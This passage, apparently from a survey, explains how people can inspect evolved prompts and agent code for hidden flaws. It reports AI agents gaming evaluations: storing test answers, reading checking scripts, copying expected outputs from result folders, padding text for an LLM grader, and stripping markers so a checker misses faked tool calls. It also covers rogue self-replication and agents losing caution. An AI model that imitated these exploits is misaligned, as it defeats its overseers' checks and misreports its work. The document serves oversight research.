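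In two of the three settings, no evolved prompt earned as much reward as reinforcement learning did. Some strategies may be hard to put into words, or GEPA's few large edits may have missed them. Biddulph and Carroll partly closed the gap by showing GEPA sample answers from a trained model, and this helped even when they withheld that model's reasoning. The shortfall matters little to someone who wants to know what a prompt does, but it matters more to someone who reads evolved prompts to find the flaws in a reward, because the prompts may not reveal all of them.

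### Lessons named after test tasks

Biddulph and Carroll planted the flaws themselves, so they knew what to look for. Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi (2026), in *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?*, found a suspicious prompt in an ordinary comparison of search methods. They started from an agent that runs on GPT-5.5 and gave each method 200 runs to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. They tested the results on those 12 tasks alone and then with 10 new ones added. Each method then got another 200 runs on all 22 tasks.

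GEPA could change only the system prompt, which grew from 5 lines to 103 in the first round and 195 in the second. The first round added a general checklist and a list of "important lessons from prior attempts". Three of the lessons are labeled with the names of test tasks. The one for `configure-git-webserver` tells the agent to put a file called `hello.html` in the folder that the web server publishes, and gives the usual path. The second round added two more lessons, one of which contains the exact line of text and image size that a task involving the game Doom should produce.

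A reader can see the problem without knowing about language models. The task names would mean nothing to a future user, and a program could find them by comparing the prompt with the benchmark's list of tasks. The web-server lesson also includes an instruction to inspect the script that checks the agent's work before starting the task. This is sensible when the script is part of the user's project, but a test's script can reveal the answers.

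The scores are less clear. In the table, the figures for the 10 new tasks come from subtracting the results on the original 12 from those on all 22:

| Agent | Original 12 tasks | All 22 tasks | 10 new tasks alone | All 22 after the second round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unoptimised | 62.5% | 56.8% | 50% | 56.8% |
| GEPA | 70.8% | 54.5% | 35% | 72.7% |
| Meta Harness | 66.6% | 68.2% | 70% | 59.1% |
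| RELAI-VCL | 79.2% | 72.7% | 65% | 77.3% |

GEPA's score fell from 70.8% to 54.5% partly because the new tasks were harder for the unoptimised agent too, so the fair comparison is between the two agents on the same tasks. On all 22 tasks, GEPA's agent scored 54.5% and the unoptimised one 56.8%. Each task ran twice, so the difference is one run out of 44. On the ten new tasks alone, GEPA's agent scored 35% and the unoptimised one 50%, a difference of three runs out of 20. By the formula for paired tests, a difference must be at least roughly 30 to 45 points to be detected reliably with ten tasks run twice.

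The text is therefore better evidence than the scores in this case. The named lessons show that the search stored details of its test, while the scores are only consistent with those details not helping elsewhere. GEPA's agent reached 72.7% on the 22 tasks after the second round, but the search had used all of them by then, so no separate set was left to check whether the gain was real.

RELAI-VCL won the comparison, and all three researchers work for RELAI, the company that makes it. RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already do, and Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule filters out narrow shortcuts. The results offer limited support for this, because RELAI-VCL's final lead over GEPA was two runs out of 44, and Meta Harness, which edits the agent's code, did better by one run on the 10 new tasks.

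RELAI-VCL's changes contain no task names or literal answers, so a text search for these would find nothing. But the changes include code that looks for the scripts that check a task, and the second round extended that search to more folders. One added instruction is for the agent to inspect such scripts so that it knows "what a checker will request". This resembles the advice in GEPA's web-server lesson, but is written as a general rule. Whether this is good practice or cheating by reading the answers depends on which files the agent could reach, which an inspector would have to check in the run logs.

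In Meta Harness, by contrast, an edit that sounds harmless may have lowered the score. The second-round edit shortens long, repetitive terminal output, such as progress bars and installation logs. With this edit, the agent's score on the 22 tasks fell from 68.2% to 59.1%. The drop amounts to four fewer successful runs and could be chance, but if it is real, only running the agent could have revealed it.

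### A perfect score after two edits

An agent that can edit its own code can also interfere with how people measure it. Zhang and colleagues saw this when they used the Darwin Gödel Machine to stop a coding agent from faking tool use. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model. In very long conversations, the model sometimes wrote a tool call and its result as ordinary text instead of making the call. In one log it reported that six Django tests had passed, although none had run. According to *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, Sakana AI's post about the research, the invented results stayed in the conversation, so the model later took them as proof that its changes worked.

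To detect this, the agent's code added special markers to its record of each real tool call. A checking program then looked for the markers in the model's own text. The markers belonged only in the records, so if they turned up in the text, the model was imitating a tool call. Each agent attempted three SWE-bench tasks and could earn two points on each:

- up to one point if the log contained no imitated tool calls
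- up to one more, available only after the first, if the model used a tool every time the agent called on it

The final score was the average over the three tasks, with a maximum of 2.0. Three tasks is very few, but Zhang and colleagues reasoned that a model that fakes tool calls on one task will probably fake them on others.

In 150 iterations, the search found two notable agents. Agent 96 scored 1.67, which is consistent with full marks on two tasks and one point on the third. In its lineage, the search first improved the records of tool use, then tried several remedies for faked tool calls, such as deleting an imitated call from the model's text when no real call was made. Agent 114 scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but the model still faked tool calls.

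A short change produced agent 114. The old code stored each tool's name, input and result with the markers attached. The new code stores them in a "structured format" without the markers, with a comment that this replaces the "text markers". With no markers in the records, the model presumably had none to copy, so the checker found nothing.

The agent's instructions prohibited changing the markers. Zhang and colleagues had also hidden the checking program from the agent, because they had found that agents gamed the score more often when they could see the program. Hiding it did not prevent the exploit. The diff doesn't show whether the model meant to defeat the check or was only tidying the code, and the search would have rewarded the edit either way.

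Sakana AI reasonably credits the recorded lineage with making the exploit quick to catch, but the diff alone was not enough to reveal it. To someone who did not know that the checker depends on the markers, the edit would look like a routine formatting change with an accurate comment. An inspector should therefore read the grading code before the diffs and list everything in the agent that the code relies on.

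A rule that flags every edit to logging would have caught agent 114, but it would also have flagged agent 96, whose changes to the records were part of an honest attempt, so someone would still have to read the flagged code. Keeping the measurement where the agent can't change it would be safer. For example, if a separate program had counted the real tool calls, an inspector could have compared that count with the calls the model described, whatever format the agent used for its own records.

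### Exploits that show only in the runs

Reading the final variant sometimes reveals nothing about whether its score was honestly earned. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes failures from several months of automatic prompt searches on contract review, legal compliance and code assessment. It is one engineer's account, based on small test suites and mostly single-run scores, but it covers kinds of gaming that the other studies do not.

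In early runs, agents could read a folder of results from previous evaluations. They found the expected answer to the current case there and copied it, scoring 47 out of 47 on a suite of contracts. In a clean environment without file access, the same instructions scored 68.1%. The exploit depended on the folder, so an inspector would have had to read the run logs to find it. In one log, the agent wrote in its reasoning that it would output the expected text exactly.

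A faulty test case exposed the copying. To pass it, an agent had to report a full stop in a standard opening paragraph as a fatal violation, which no honest reading of the contract would support. The agents that passed all 47 cases must have got that answer from somewhere else. Wahi now plants one impossible case in each suite so that a perfect score triggers an audit. This takes little effort and catches copied answers however the agent obtained them, but it misses exploits that leave the score short of perfect.

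Another search exploited its grader, a language model that judged whether the agent's explanations agreed with those of human reviewers and gave a lot of weight to certain terms. The evolved prompt instructed the agent to begin every explanation with a fixed preamble full of those terms. The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, while the agent's precision at finding faults did not change. A reader could see the preamble in the prompt but might well take it for house style. The separate figure for precision showed that the higher pass rate was not a real improvement.

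Evolutionary search can raise a score by deleting instructions the agent needs. In one case, a data error labelled a contract as compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission, but the grader marked the report as a mistake. The search then removed the tax rules from the prompt, which raised the score and made the agent worse at its job. Nothing in the final prompt looks wrong, so a reviewer can find the deletion only by checking a diff and reading the removed lines as carefully as the added ones.

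Reading evolved prompts and code works best for catching crude failures. One search revised the instructions for a model that rates code from 1 to 5. An edit replaced all the rating criteria with a placeholder, and the model stopped producing ratings. The scoring program recorded a 3 for each missing rating, which happened to be closer to the human average than the model's earlier ratings. The average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the search promoted the empty instructions. The prompt had passed every automatic check, but a person who looked at it found the problem.

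A single total can also hide a bad trade between its parts. Google Cloud's *Reward hacking prevention*, a guide for users of the code-evolving system AlphaEvolve, warns about scores of the form

score = quality − w × penalty

where the penalty is for breaking a constraint and w is its weight. Suppose that w is 0.5. A program with a quality of 95 and a penalty of 10 then scores 90 and beats a program that obeys the constraint and scores 88. The guide recommends a much larger weight. An inspector who has only the total cannot see the violation, so the archive should store each part of the score separately.

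### Testing on fresh tasks

The usual test of an evolved variant is to run it on tasks that the search never used. The model that writes the edits must not see those tasks either, or it can store their details in the prompt. Wahi's system splits each suite once, at the start, and shows the editing model only the training part. After each round it reports only the total score on the held-out part, and it warns when the training score rises but the held-out score does not. People inspecting the variants must also avoid repeatedly choosing whichever does best on the held-out tasks, because that makes those tasks part of the search.

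Small held-out sets are common and prove little. Wahi's largest suite had 81 training cases and 19 held-out cases. One search raised the training score by 11.1 points and the held-out score by 10.5, which Wahi considers the only result in the study that supports a claim of general improvement. The held-out gain amounts to two cases. Repeated runs of an unchanged suite usually differed by at most one case, so the gain may be more than random variation between runs. But it is still weak evidence of how the score would have changed on another 19 contracts.

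The formula for paired tests gives a better idea of the size needed. Suppose that a search claims a gain of 10 points and that the old and new versions differ on 20% of tasks. To confirm a gain of that size, an inspector needs about

N = 7.84 × (0.20 − 0.01) / 0.01 ≈ 150 fresh tasks

Few agent benchmarks have that many tasks left over after a search, so the only source of new tasks is often a second benchmark, which tests something slightly different. When Zhang and colleagues tested their best Polyglot agent on SWE-bench, it scored 24.5%, compared with 20.0% for the starting agent. If the test had 200 tasks, as their larger SWE-bench tests did, the difference is nine tasks and could be noise. The transfer from SWE-bench to Polyglot doubled the score, which is much stronger evidence of a real improvement.

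Another test is to change the model. Zhang and colleagues also ran the evolved SWE-bench agent with two other models on 200 of the benchmark's tasks. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of them, compared with 19.0% for the starting agent. With o3-mini, the figures were 33.0% and 23.0%. These results suggest that the evolved code does not depend on the quirks of one model. It may still be tailored to the benchmark, because the 200 tasks probably included tasks used in the search.

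Testing on fresh tasks reveals memorised details but not flaws in the grading. The Terminal-Bench prompt, whose lessons were about particular tasks, would fail on fresh tasks, and so would an overfitted program, such as those in EvoTrace that lost points on private tests. But the sycophancy prompt would earn just as much with new simulated users, because the reward would still favour agreeing with the trusting ones. The preamble of favoured terms would still score well with the same grader on new contracts, and the same checker would miss the agent's removal of the markers on any task. To catch these exploits, the inspector has to change the measure as well as the tasks, for instance by having an expert mark a sample of the answers without seeing the automatic scores.

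### Confirming a suspicion

The table lists the signs to check for, roughly from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

| Sign | Does it appear in the text? | How to confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Names of test tasks, file paths from the test, literal answers | Yes, and a program can search for them | Run the variant on fresh tasks |
| Mentions of a reward, grader or checking script | Yes, unless the search has found a general way to say it | Read the run logs to see which files the agent opened |
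| Edits to logging, grading or the handling of errors | Yes, but they can look like tidying | Restore the original code and score again |
| Deleted rules | Only in the diff | Put the rules back and have an expert mark the cases they cover |
| Wording that suits the grader | Partly, because it can look like a matter of style | Use a different grader, or a measure that wording cannot affect |
| Copied answers | No, only in the run logs | Remove access to the files and run the test again |
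| Cheating that the model did before the search | No, only in its answers | Test the starting version for the same behaviour |

Once an inspector suspects a particular part, the most direct test is to remove it and score the variant again, both on the search's own test and on an independent measure:

| Search score after removal | Independent measure after removal | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
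| Falls | Stays the same or rises | The part exploited the score |
| Falls | Falls | The part does useful work |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The part is padding, or other wording has the same effect |
| Stays the same | Rises | The part does harm that the test can't detect |

The refund prompt belongs in the first row because deleting "if unsure, yes" lowers its test score but makes it more accurate on the shop's real mail. An inspector who saw only the test score would have restored the instruction.

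Deleting a whole passage can remove useful advice along with test details, because the two often share a sentence. The web-server lesson in GEPA's prompt includes a sound rule: check that a file is in the folder the server publishes. It would be better to keep that rule, remove `hello.html`, the task name and the instruction to read the checking script, and run the edited prompt on other server tasks. If the gain remains, the agent had learned something about web servers as well as about the test.

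## Following a whole population of variants

The methods so far deal with one variant or one short lineage. Someone overseeing an ongoing search has more to read, because any variant in the archive may become the parent of the next version that people use. One person could read everything in a small search, but this would take so long that most inspectors will have to choose which part to read.

### How long a full reading takes

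A rough estimate needs three numbers:

hours = edits × changed lines per edit / lines read per hour

Pelleriti and colleagues report that a typical run in EvoTrace made 99 edits. Zhang and colleagues ran their hyperagent searches for 80, 100 or 200 steps.

Software engineers have long measured how fast people can read code and still find its defects. *The Impact of Design and Code Reviews on Software Quality* (Kemerer and Paulk, 2009) analysed reviews of several hundred programs. Reviewers who read at most 200 lines an hour found more than half of the defects, and speed made a difference even after allowing for the developers' ability. *The Cost and Benefits of Static Analysis During Development* (Nichols, 2020) reports data from an avionics organisation where colleagues inspected code at about 214 lines an hour and found 68% of its defects. Developers who checked their own code at over 700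 lines an hour found 14%, and Nichols estimates that they would have found none without an automatic checking tool. Some of the gap between colleagues and developers may exist because people tend to overlook their own mistakes.

The number of changed lines per edit has to be assumed. The examples that Pelleriti and colleagues print range from a single changed number to a new block of 127 lines, and the `PerformanceTracker` class that a hyperagent wrote is nearly 40 lines long as printed. The table uses 40 lines as the middle case and a reading speed of 200 lines an hour.

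| What the inspector reads | Edits | 10 lines per edit | 40 lines per edit | 120 lines per edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The lineage of one winner | 6 | 20 minutes | 1.2 hours | 3.6 hours |
| A typical run | 99 | 5 hours | 20 hours | 59 hours |
| All 121 runs in EvoTrace | 10,479 | 520 hours | 2,100 hours | 6,300 hours |

In the middle case, reading one run takes 20 hours, or half a working week, and reading all of EvoTrace takes more than a working year. *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (2007) gives two hours as the usual limit for one inspection, because people become less careful after that, so one run would take ten sessions. Reading faster would save time, but in one of the older studies the paper collects, reviewers found 78% fewer errors per line at 750 lines an hour than at 150.

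Even after 20 hours of careful inspection, a third to a half of the defects would probably remain undiscovered. These rates come from fairly formal inspections, and everyday code review may find fewer defects. *The End of Code Review* (2026) cites a study at Microsoft which concluded that reviews there did not find deep logic errors and were mainly useful for sharing knowledge and keeping code maintainable.

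The estimate leaves out the time to run tests, which an inspector needs for any edit to a prompt. However, software could reduce the reading by hiding added lines that the lineage had already contained, which make up about 30% of added lines in EvoTrace.

### Two studies of people exploring a search

Liang and colleagues studied how people cope with this amount of material, first with an existing viewer and then with their own viewer, EvoMaestro.

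The first study involved three software engineers and five graduate students, all of whom were used to reading code and working with language models. Each explored a finished search of about 50 programs in the web viewer that comes with ShinkaEvolve. The programs planned a drone's route, balancing flight length, noise near schools and radio signal strength. Participants explored for about 15 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered questions.

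Their main complaint was that code and scores did not show the idea behind a program. Two of them found the short descriptions of edits very helpful, but these were in a place that was easy to miss. Some said the viewer gave them nothing to focus on, and several wanted it to dim the low-scoring programs. They could compare a program only with its parent, and when the two scores were close, it was hard to see which was higher.

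One of the paper's co-authors, a doctoral student in theoretical computer science, had these problems even after using the viewer extensively. He routinely pasted programs into ChatGPT to ask what they did, and wrote scores and program numbers on paper to compare them.

EvoMaestro first shows the whole population as a tree that grows outwards from the starting programs, with a written summary of the strategies tried so far. Clicking a program shows a description of its edit, and users can go one level deeper to see the code. A chat assistant explains a program or the difference between two programs, and attaches notes to particular lines. Users can also steer the search by suggesting an edit, merging two programs or blocking one from producing new variants.

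The co-author used EvoMaestro for about 16 hours over seven days, on a search that produced more than 200 programs for routing traffic in a computing cluster. At 40 lines per edit, reading them all carefully would have taken about 40 hours, so he must have been selective. His most useful question was whether the best programs used all of the 50 seconds each was allowed. He could answer it without reading code, because the run records showed that the longest took 20 seconds. He told the model to keep searching until just before the limit, and the score rose from about 44,000 to 44,500. He also banned a program whose lineage had become much more complicated for very little gain. The case shows a workable routine, but he had helped shape the design and was strongly motivated to make it work.

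In the second study, 12 people, including three from the first study, used both viewers. The two tasks were the drone route and assigning computing jobs to servers, each with about 50 existing programs. Liang and colleagues varied the order of the viewers and which viewer was paired with which task, so that neither would favour one viewer. With each viewer, participants spent 15 minutes understanding the search and 10 minutes planning or making changes to it.

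| Measure (median, on a scale of 1 to 7) | ShinkaEvolve viewer | EvoMaestro |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the search (higher is better) | 5.0 | 6.0 |
| Ease of use (higher is better) | 5.0 | 7.0 |
| Overall workload (lower is better) | 4.25 | 3.08 |
| Frustration (lower is better) | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Own success at the task (lower is better) | 3.0 | 3.0 |

The chat assistant got the highest average rating of any item, 6.42 out of 7. One participant said it saved "a tremendous amount of time", though another chose not to use it because its answers were too long.

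### Feeling informed and being right

All of these figures are ratings. Liang and colleagues collected questionnaires, a standard workload survey, written answers and interviews, but they report no score for how accurately participants described the programs. The answers could have been graded, since participants had to describe the main strategies and point out any programs that exploited a weakness in the scoring. Grading them against an answer key would have shown whether the better-liked viewer also led to better answers.

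The closest thing to such a measure is the last row of the table, where participants rated their own success and the median was the same for both viewers. People can overrate or underrate their own success, so this doesn't show that EvoMaestro failed to improve their understanding. But ratings need outside confirmation, because they differed from test scores in the Promptimizer study.

Participants also had only 15 minutes, which at 200 lines an hour is enough to read 50 lines, or one line for each program. They must have formed their views mostly from summaries, scores, pictures and the assistant's answers. This makes their praise for the assistant harder to interpret. The statement they rated was that it helped them understand solutions that would be "difficult for me to grasp on my own", and readers are least able to notice a wrong explanation of those programs.

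The comparison also gave EvoMaestro an advantage unrelated to explanation. Its users could change a live search and watch the results, whereas users of the other viewer could only write down what they would have changed. This difference may explain some of the lower frustration.

The study provides little evidence about agents in particular, because the programs were optimisation algorithms, with no tools or standing instructions for a language model. Nobody had planted harmful code in them, so the study could not measure whether either viewer helps people find it. The study does provide good evidence that people find a list of scores and diffs an unpleasant way to follow a search, and that they want to see the idea behind a program before its code.

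### Choosing what to read

People who can't read everything need a way to choose what to read, and coding agents rarely give them much guidance. The reviewers in *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026), a design study of how people check changes that span several files, complained that agents present every part of a change as equally certain, even when some parts are much less reliable than others. This can force a reviewer to check every part with the same care.

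**Jumps in the score** are the most obvious place to start. EvoMaestro flags any program that scores at least 15% higher than its parent, and users can change the threshold. This rule finds most of the edits that explain a variant's success, but it misses gradual change. Five edits that each raise the score by 10% raise it by 61% together, yet none of them is flagged. In the refund example, adding "if unsure, yes" raised the score by 10.5%, from 76 to 84, so the default threshold would have missed the one edit that exploited the test. The rule also misses edits that leave the score unchanged, whatever else they do.

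A large jump may not reflect a real improvement either. On one contest problem, Pelleriti and colleagues found that the final programs from three of the four search frameworks did worse than their starting programs on private tests, even though they did better on the public ones. Across their data, the choice of problem predicted this kind of failure better than the choice of framework. If one run on a problem overfitted, an inspector should be suspicious of the other runs on that problem.

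**Unusual strategies** are another reason to look closer. EvoMaestro turns the model's description of each edit, along with its reasoning, into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The difference between two programs is then

d = 1 − cos(e₁, e₂)

where e₁ and e₂ are their embeddings and cos is the cosine of the angle between them. The difference is 0 when the two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 when they are at right angles. This can bring out a new idea even if its score is poor. But it compares what the model wrote about its edits, so an exploit with an ordinary description will look ordinary. Users can switch to embeddings of the code itself. An inspector could also compare the two measures and read the programs whose descriptions are close to their neighbours' but whose code is not.

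**A random sample** depends on neither the score nor the description, so it is the only one of these rules that gives a fair estimate of how common a problem is. However, it often misses rare problems. Suppose an inspector reads 20 of 100 edits, which takes about four hours at 40 lines per edit. If one edit is harmful, the sample has an 80% chance of missing it. If five are harmful, it has a 32% chance of missing them all. Even if the inspector recognises every harmful edit, finding none in the 20 is still compatible with about 12 among the 100.

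**Reading every change to a sensitive part** is the best rule for rare but serious problems. The inspector lists the code that handles logging, scoring, permissions, deletion, network access and limits on attempts, and a program picks out each diff that touches it. If that is one edit in ten, the reading takes two hours per run. The rule depends on a complete list, and even a harmless-looking format can belong on it, as shown by the agent that removed the markers from its own records. Leaving out prompts would be a bigger gap, because a new sentence in a system prompt can tell the agent to skip a check without changing the code that performs it. The list should therefore also include all standing instructions.

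Reviewers may also need a reminder of what to look for in these parts. *A Roadmap on Modern Code Review* (2024) reports that only about 1% of code review comments concern security. Perhaps few of the changes raised security questions, but we can't assume from this figure that an ordinary review will cover them.

The rules miss different things, so it makes sense to combine them. For a run of 100 edits, an inspector could read the full lineage of the variant in use (6 edits), all changes to sensitive parts (say 10) and a random sample of the rest (20). That takes about seven hours, compared with 20 hours for all 100 edits. Checking score jumps outside the lineage can usually wait, because they don't affect the variant in use. But if the search continues, the check on sensitive parts has to cover every branch, because later variants can inherit a bad edit from a side branch.

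### How far to trust a model's explanation

All the time-saving methods rely to some extent on text that a model wrote about the code. The largest study of such text covers pull requests, which are proposed changes to a shared project that come with a written description. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) examined 23,247 pull requests from five coding agents and found that 406 (1.7%) had descriptions clearly inconsistent with the code. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot.

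The true rate is probably higher. Gong and colleagues used an automatic detector and tested it on 600 pull requests that people had labelled by hand. About 74% of the cases it flagged were real mismatches (its precision), and it found about 55% of all the real ones (its recall). A rough correction is

true rate ≈ flagged rate × precision / recall = 1.7% × 0.742 / 0.548 ≈ 2.3%

This is only approximate because the 600 were not a simple random sample. The more serious limitation is that the detector does not check whether a description gets the logic right. It checks whether the description's length suits the size of the change, whether the kinds of file it mentions are the kinds that changed, and whether its wording suits the type of task. The Darwin Gödel Machine's false statement in 2025 that its new function keeps tool results "as is" would probably have passed, because the edit did concern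 the function it described.

Two annotators also sorted 432 descriptions that were partly or wholly out of line with the code:

| Fault | Share | Consequence for an inspector |
|---|---|---|
| Claims a change that the code does not contain | 45.4% | The inspector credits the variant with a feature or safeguard it lacks |
| Leaves out significant changes | 22.0% | The inspector may never look at them |
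| Generic or placeholder text | 18.8% | The inspector learns nothing, but can see that |

Omissions are especially troublesome for someone using descriptions to decide what to read. They were the most common fault in pull requests that reorganised code, at 40.5%, and busy readers are most likely to skip such edits. Human reviewers noticed some of the problems, or at least rejected the changes. They accepted 28.3% of the pull requests with clear mismatches, compared with 80.0% of the others, but 115 mismatched changes still entered the projects.

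If descriptions of edits in a search had the same error rates, a lineage of six edits would have about a 10% chance of containing at least one grossly wrong description at the average rate, and a 42% chance at Copilot's rate. The comparison is loose because some agents may open a pull request before doing the work, which would explain part of the high rate of missing changes, and because the agents that wrote these descriptions are no longer the newest.

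Longer explanations, such as those from a chat assistant, have been tested less. Liang and colleagues warn that theirs may be "plausible yet incorrect" and that experts could miss the errors, especially outside their own field. A model and a person often disagreed even on simple labels, such as the types of edit in EvoTrace.

A second model can check the first. *HalluJudge* (2026) describes an automatic check that flags review comments with no basis in the code they discuss. On software projects at Atlassian, it reached an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.85 out of 1. Each check cost less than a cent, so running it on every edit in a search would be affordable. But its verdicts matched developers' preferences about the comments only 67% of the time, and a comment that refers to real code can still misjudge it.

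An easy check is to give a second model the diff without the original description and ask what changed. An inspector can then read the edits where the two descriptions disagree. This should catch many omissions and invented changes. It won't catch mistakes that both models make, which are most likely when the code has misleading names or comments.

*The End of Code Review* goes further and argues that coding agents should replace human inspection. Its evidence that people seldom find deep errors is a fair criticism of review as most companies practise it. But that evidence doesn't show that agents describe changes accurately, and the mismatches in pull requests show that they sometimes don't. A model's explanation is most useful to an inspector when it can be tested. For example, an inspector can check "This loop stops early to save time" against the run times, as the co-author did with the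 50-second limit. To check "This improves robustness", the inspector would first need to know which failures should become rarer.

### When a search outruns its readers

The hyperagents paper warns that such systems could evolve faster than people can audit them. By the reading estimate, one person reading carefully for four hours a day can follow about 20 edits of 40 lines each, so a system that makes more edits than that per day would outpace a single reader.

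The Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench run made 80 attempts in about two weeks, or fewer than six a day. Reading each edit as it was made would have taken a little over an hour a day. Most of the two weeks presumably went to running and testing the agents, which would take less time with more computers or faster models. If the same search finished in a day, its edits would take 16 hours to read. Zhang and colleagues repeated each of their hyperagent experiments five times, so a method that ran for 100 steps produced about 500 variants, which would take roughly 100 hours to read.

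Zhang and colleagues log every prompt, tool call, diff and test result, and have published the logs so that outsiders can audit a search after it ends. The diffs still take just as long to read, and an agent already in use could do harm in the meantime. To reduce the danger from code nobody has read yet, they ran the agents' code in isolated containers with limited resources and no general access to the internet. They expect such safeguards to become harder to maintain as the systems grow more capable, and they see the main problem as deciding how much to trust systems that people cannot fully interpret.

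Slowing the search can also help people follow it. EvoMaestro has a mode that pauses after each generation and another that makes one program at a time. Either would let a person keep up, but the search would lose most of its speed. Pausing only when an edit touches a sensitive part would slow it less.

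## Whether a reader could recognise harmful drift in a rogue lineage

Every search described so far had an owner who chose the test, kept the records and could stop the run. A rogue lineage, meaning a population of agents that copied and modified itself without supervision, would have no owner. An inspector who obtained a few copies would have to work out whether there was harmful drift, meaning that the agents were becoming more dangerous over the generations.

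As of December 2026, no such rogue lineage has been publicly documented, though some of the ingredients exist. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) separates break-ins and break-outs by AI systems, which have already happened, from full escape, which was still hypothetical in October. Gizmodo reported the best-known incidents, which happened during tests in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's models hacked into the AI company Hugging Face, and Anthropic's Claude gained access to the systems of three organisations.

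Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* describes tests by Palisade Research in which AI agents broke into vulnerable computers and launched working copies of themselves there. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 467*, describes a similar prototype from university researchers. Zhou and Freeman (2026), in *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, estimate that small models may be months away from copying themselves across household devices. Besides copying itself, a rogue lineage would need changes that pass from parent to child, and some variants would have to spread better than others.

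Drift could give agents a new aim, such as collecting passwords, or make them less cautious, so that they do things their ancestors would have refused. A reader has a fair chance of finding a new aim in the text, but a loss of caution is much harder to find by reading because it may not correspond to any particular sentence.

### What the inspector would be missing

Even in the hyperagent searches, Zhang and colleagues kept the model and the test fixed, and in the main experiments they also fixed how parents were chosen. Nobody would hold any of these constant in a rogue lineage.

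| Record | What might remain in a rogue lineage | What the inspector could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Archive and parentage | A few captured copies | Group them by the edits they share |
| Stated reasons for edits | Notes that the agents keep for their own use, if any | Treat them as leads to test |
| Fitness function | Nothing in writing; the variants that spread are the ones that survive | See which variants are common |
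| Run logs | Traces on seized computers or at a model provider | Look for harmful actions |
| Exact model | Model files on the computer, or a provider's records | Run the copy in isolation; without the model, try likely substitutes |
| Starting version | Possibly a public agent | Compare the copy with it |

Without records of scores and parent versions, an inspector could still read the prompts and code and compare one copy with another. An inspector who can identify the model could also use ablation, removing passages to see which ones affect behaviour, but this would not show which passages helped the lineage to spread. The inspector could no longer look for jumps in the score or compare a version with its immediate parent.

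Comparing copies can partly replace the archive. Suppose, purely for illustration, that each generation has a 2% chance of rewriting any given passage. A passage that makes no difference would survive 100 generations unchanged with a probability of

0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 13%

If a passage is identical in five branches that separated 100 generations ago, the probability of that happening by chance is about 1 in 24,000. An inspector should read such a passage early, because the variants that lost it may have died out. Biologists use the same reasoning to find important stretches of DNA.

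The method would work less well on text that language models edit. Models tend to leave passages alone unless there is a reason to change them, so licence notices and standard setup code would also last. A passage that helps the agents survive may also be harmless.

### Why a new aim might be easy to find

If every copy uses the same model, any inherited difference between two agents has to be in the prompts, code and stored memories they pass on. An inspector who knows the original model and scaffold can therefore look for a new aim in a limited amount of text. Ren and colleagues recount that John von Neumann's theory of self-reproducing machines, from the late 1940s, already distinguished between the machinery that builds a copy and the description that the machinery copies and varies.

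That text would probably be in ordinary language. When one model writes instructions for another, plain wording is a reliable way to get the intended behaviour, especially if the next copy may run on a different model. The GEPA experiments with deliberately flawed rewards gave some support for this, since most of the prompts that caused frequent cheating described the exploit. But plain wording is not required, because token strings that look meaningless can also carry instructions from one model to another.

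Some harmful edits are easy to read. *SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) gave personal-assistant agents ordinary tasks, let them rewrite their own instructions, memory procedures or tools, and then tested them on tasks where those changes could be unsafe. Failures from rewritten instructions often involved a rule that overrode an earlier safety instruction and applied "always", by default or in all future tasks. A reader could search for such words in seconds, though most matches would be harmless.

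A person has also corrected drift by hand in EURISKO, a program from the early 1980s that rewrote its own problem-solving rules. Its user interpreted the results and removed unproductive changes. Ren and colleagues cite this as a weakness, because the program depended on the user's judgement, but it also shows that a person can follow a self-modifying program when the rules are explicit and the person is there throughout. Someone who seized a rogue agent after hundreds of generations would not be as familiar with it as EURISKO's user was with EURISKO.

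### Why lost caution might not appear in the text

Harmful behaviour can come from the model even when the scaffold contains no harmful instructions. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, used a search called AFlow to improve an agent's workflow for programming tasks over 20 rounds. The winning workflow generated three answers independently and chose one. It "appeared innocuous", but in tests it refused 5.6% of requests for harmful code, while the starting workflow refused 36.3%.

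Simple arithmetic could account for much of that fall. If the model refuses 36.3% of the time and the three attempts are independent, all three will be refusals in

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

of cases. A chooser that always prefers an answer to a refusal would therefore produce a refusal rate close to the one observed. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, so this can't be the whole explanation. Shao and colleagues also found that the choosing step favoured detailed answers, which could mean picking working malicious code over a harmless simulation. In either case, the model already had the tendency and the workflow amplified it. A reader looking for a harmful instruction would find none.

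Harm can also build up from many useful additions. In *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) let agents store lessons from harmless tasks, then gave them harmful tasks without changing the models themselves. All seven models carried out more of the harmful tasks on all three benchmarks. In a separate test with GPT-4o, unsafe behaviour increased with the number of lessons the agent retrieved.

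Zhao and colleagues also checked whether longer prompts alone could explain this. GPT-4o carried out 37% of one set of harmful web tasks without stored lessons and 51% with them. When the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length, it carried out 38%, so the content of the lessons mattered. Many lessons described generic steps, such as opening something and placing an object inside. They made the agent more inclined to act, but a reader who checked them one by one would correctly have judged each one harmless.

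Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Practice Makes Unsafe*, studied agents that save procedures, called skills, for later use. They mixed malicious tasks with ordinary ones, then gave each agent three harmless tasks in a new session. All 21 combinations of agent and learning method wrote unsafe skills, and in 15 the agent then did harm during the harmless tasks. A language model rated how legitimate the unsafe steps would look to a reviewer, and most averages were close to 4 out of 5. No human reviewer rated the steps, so this is only a hint that people would miss them.

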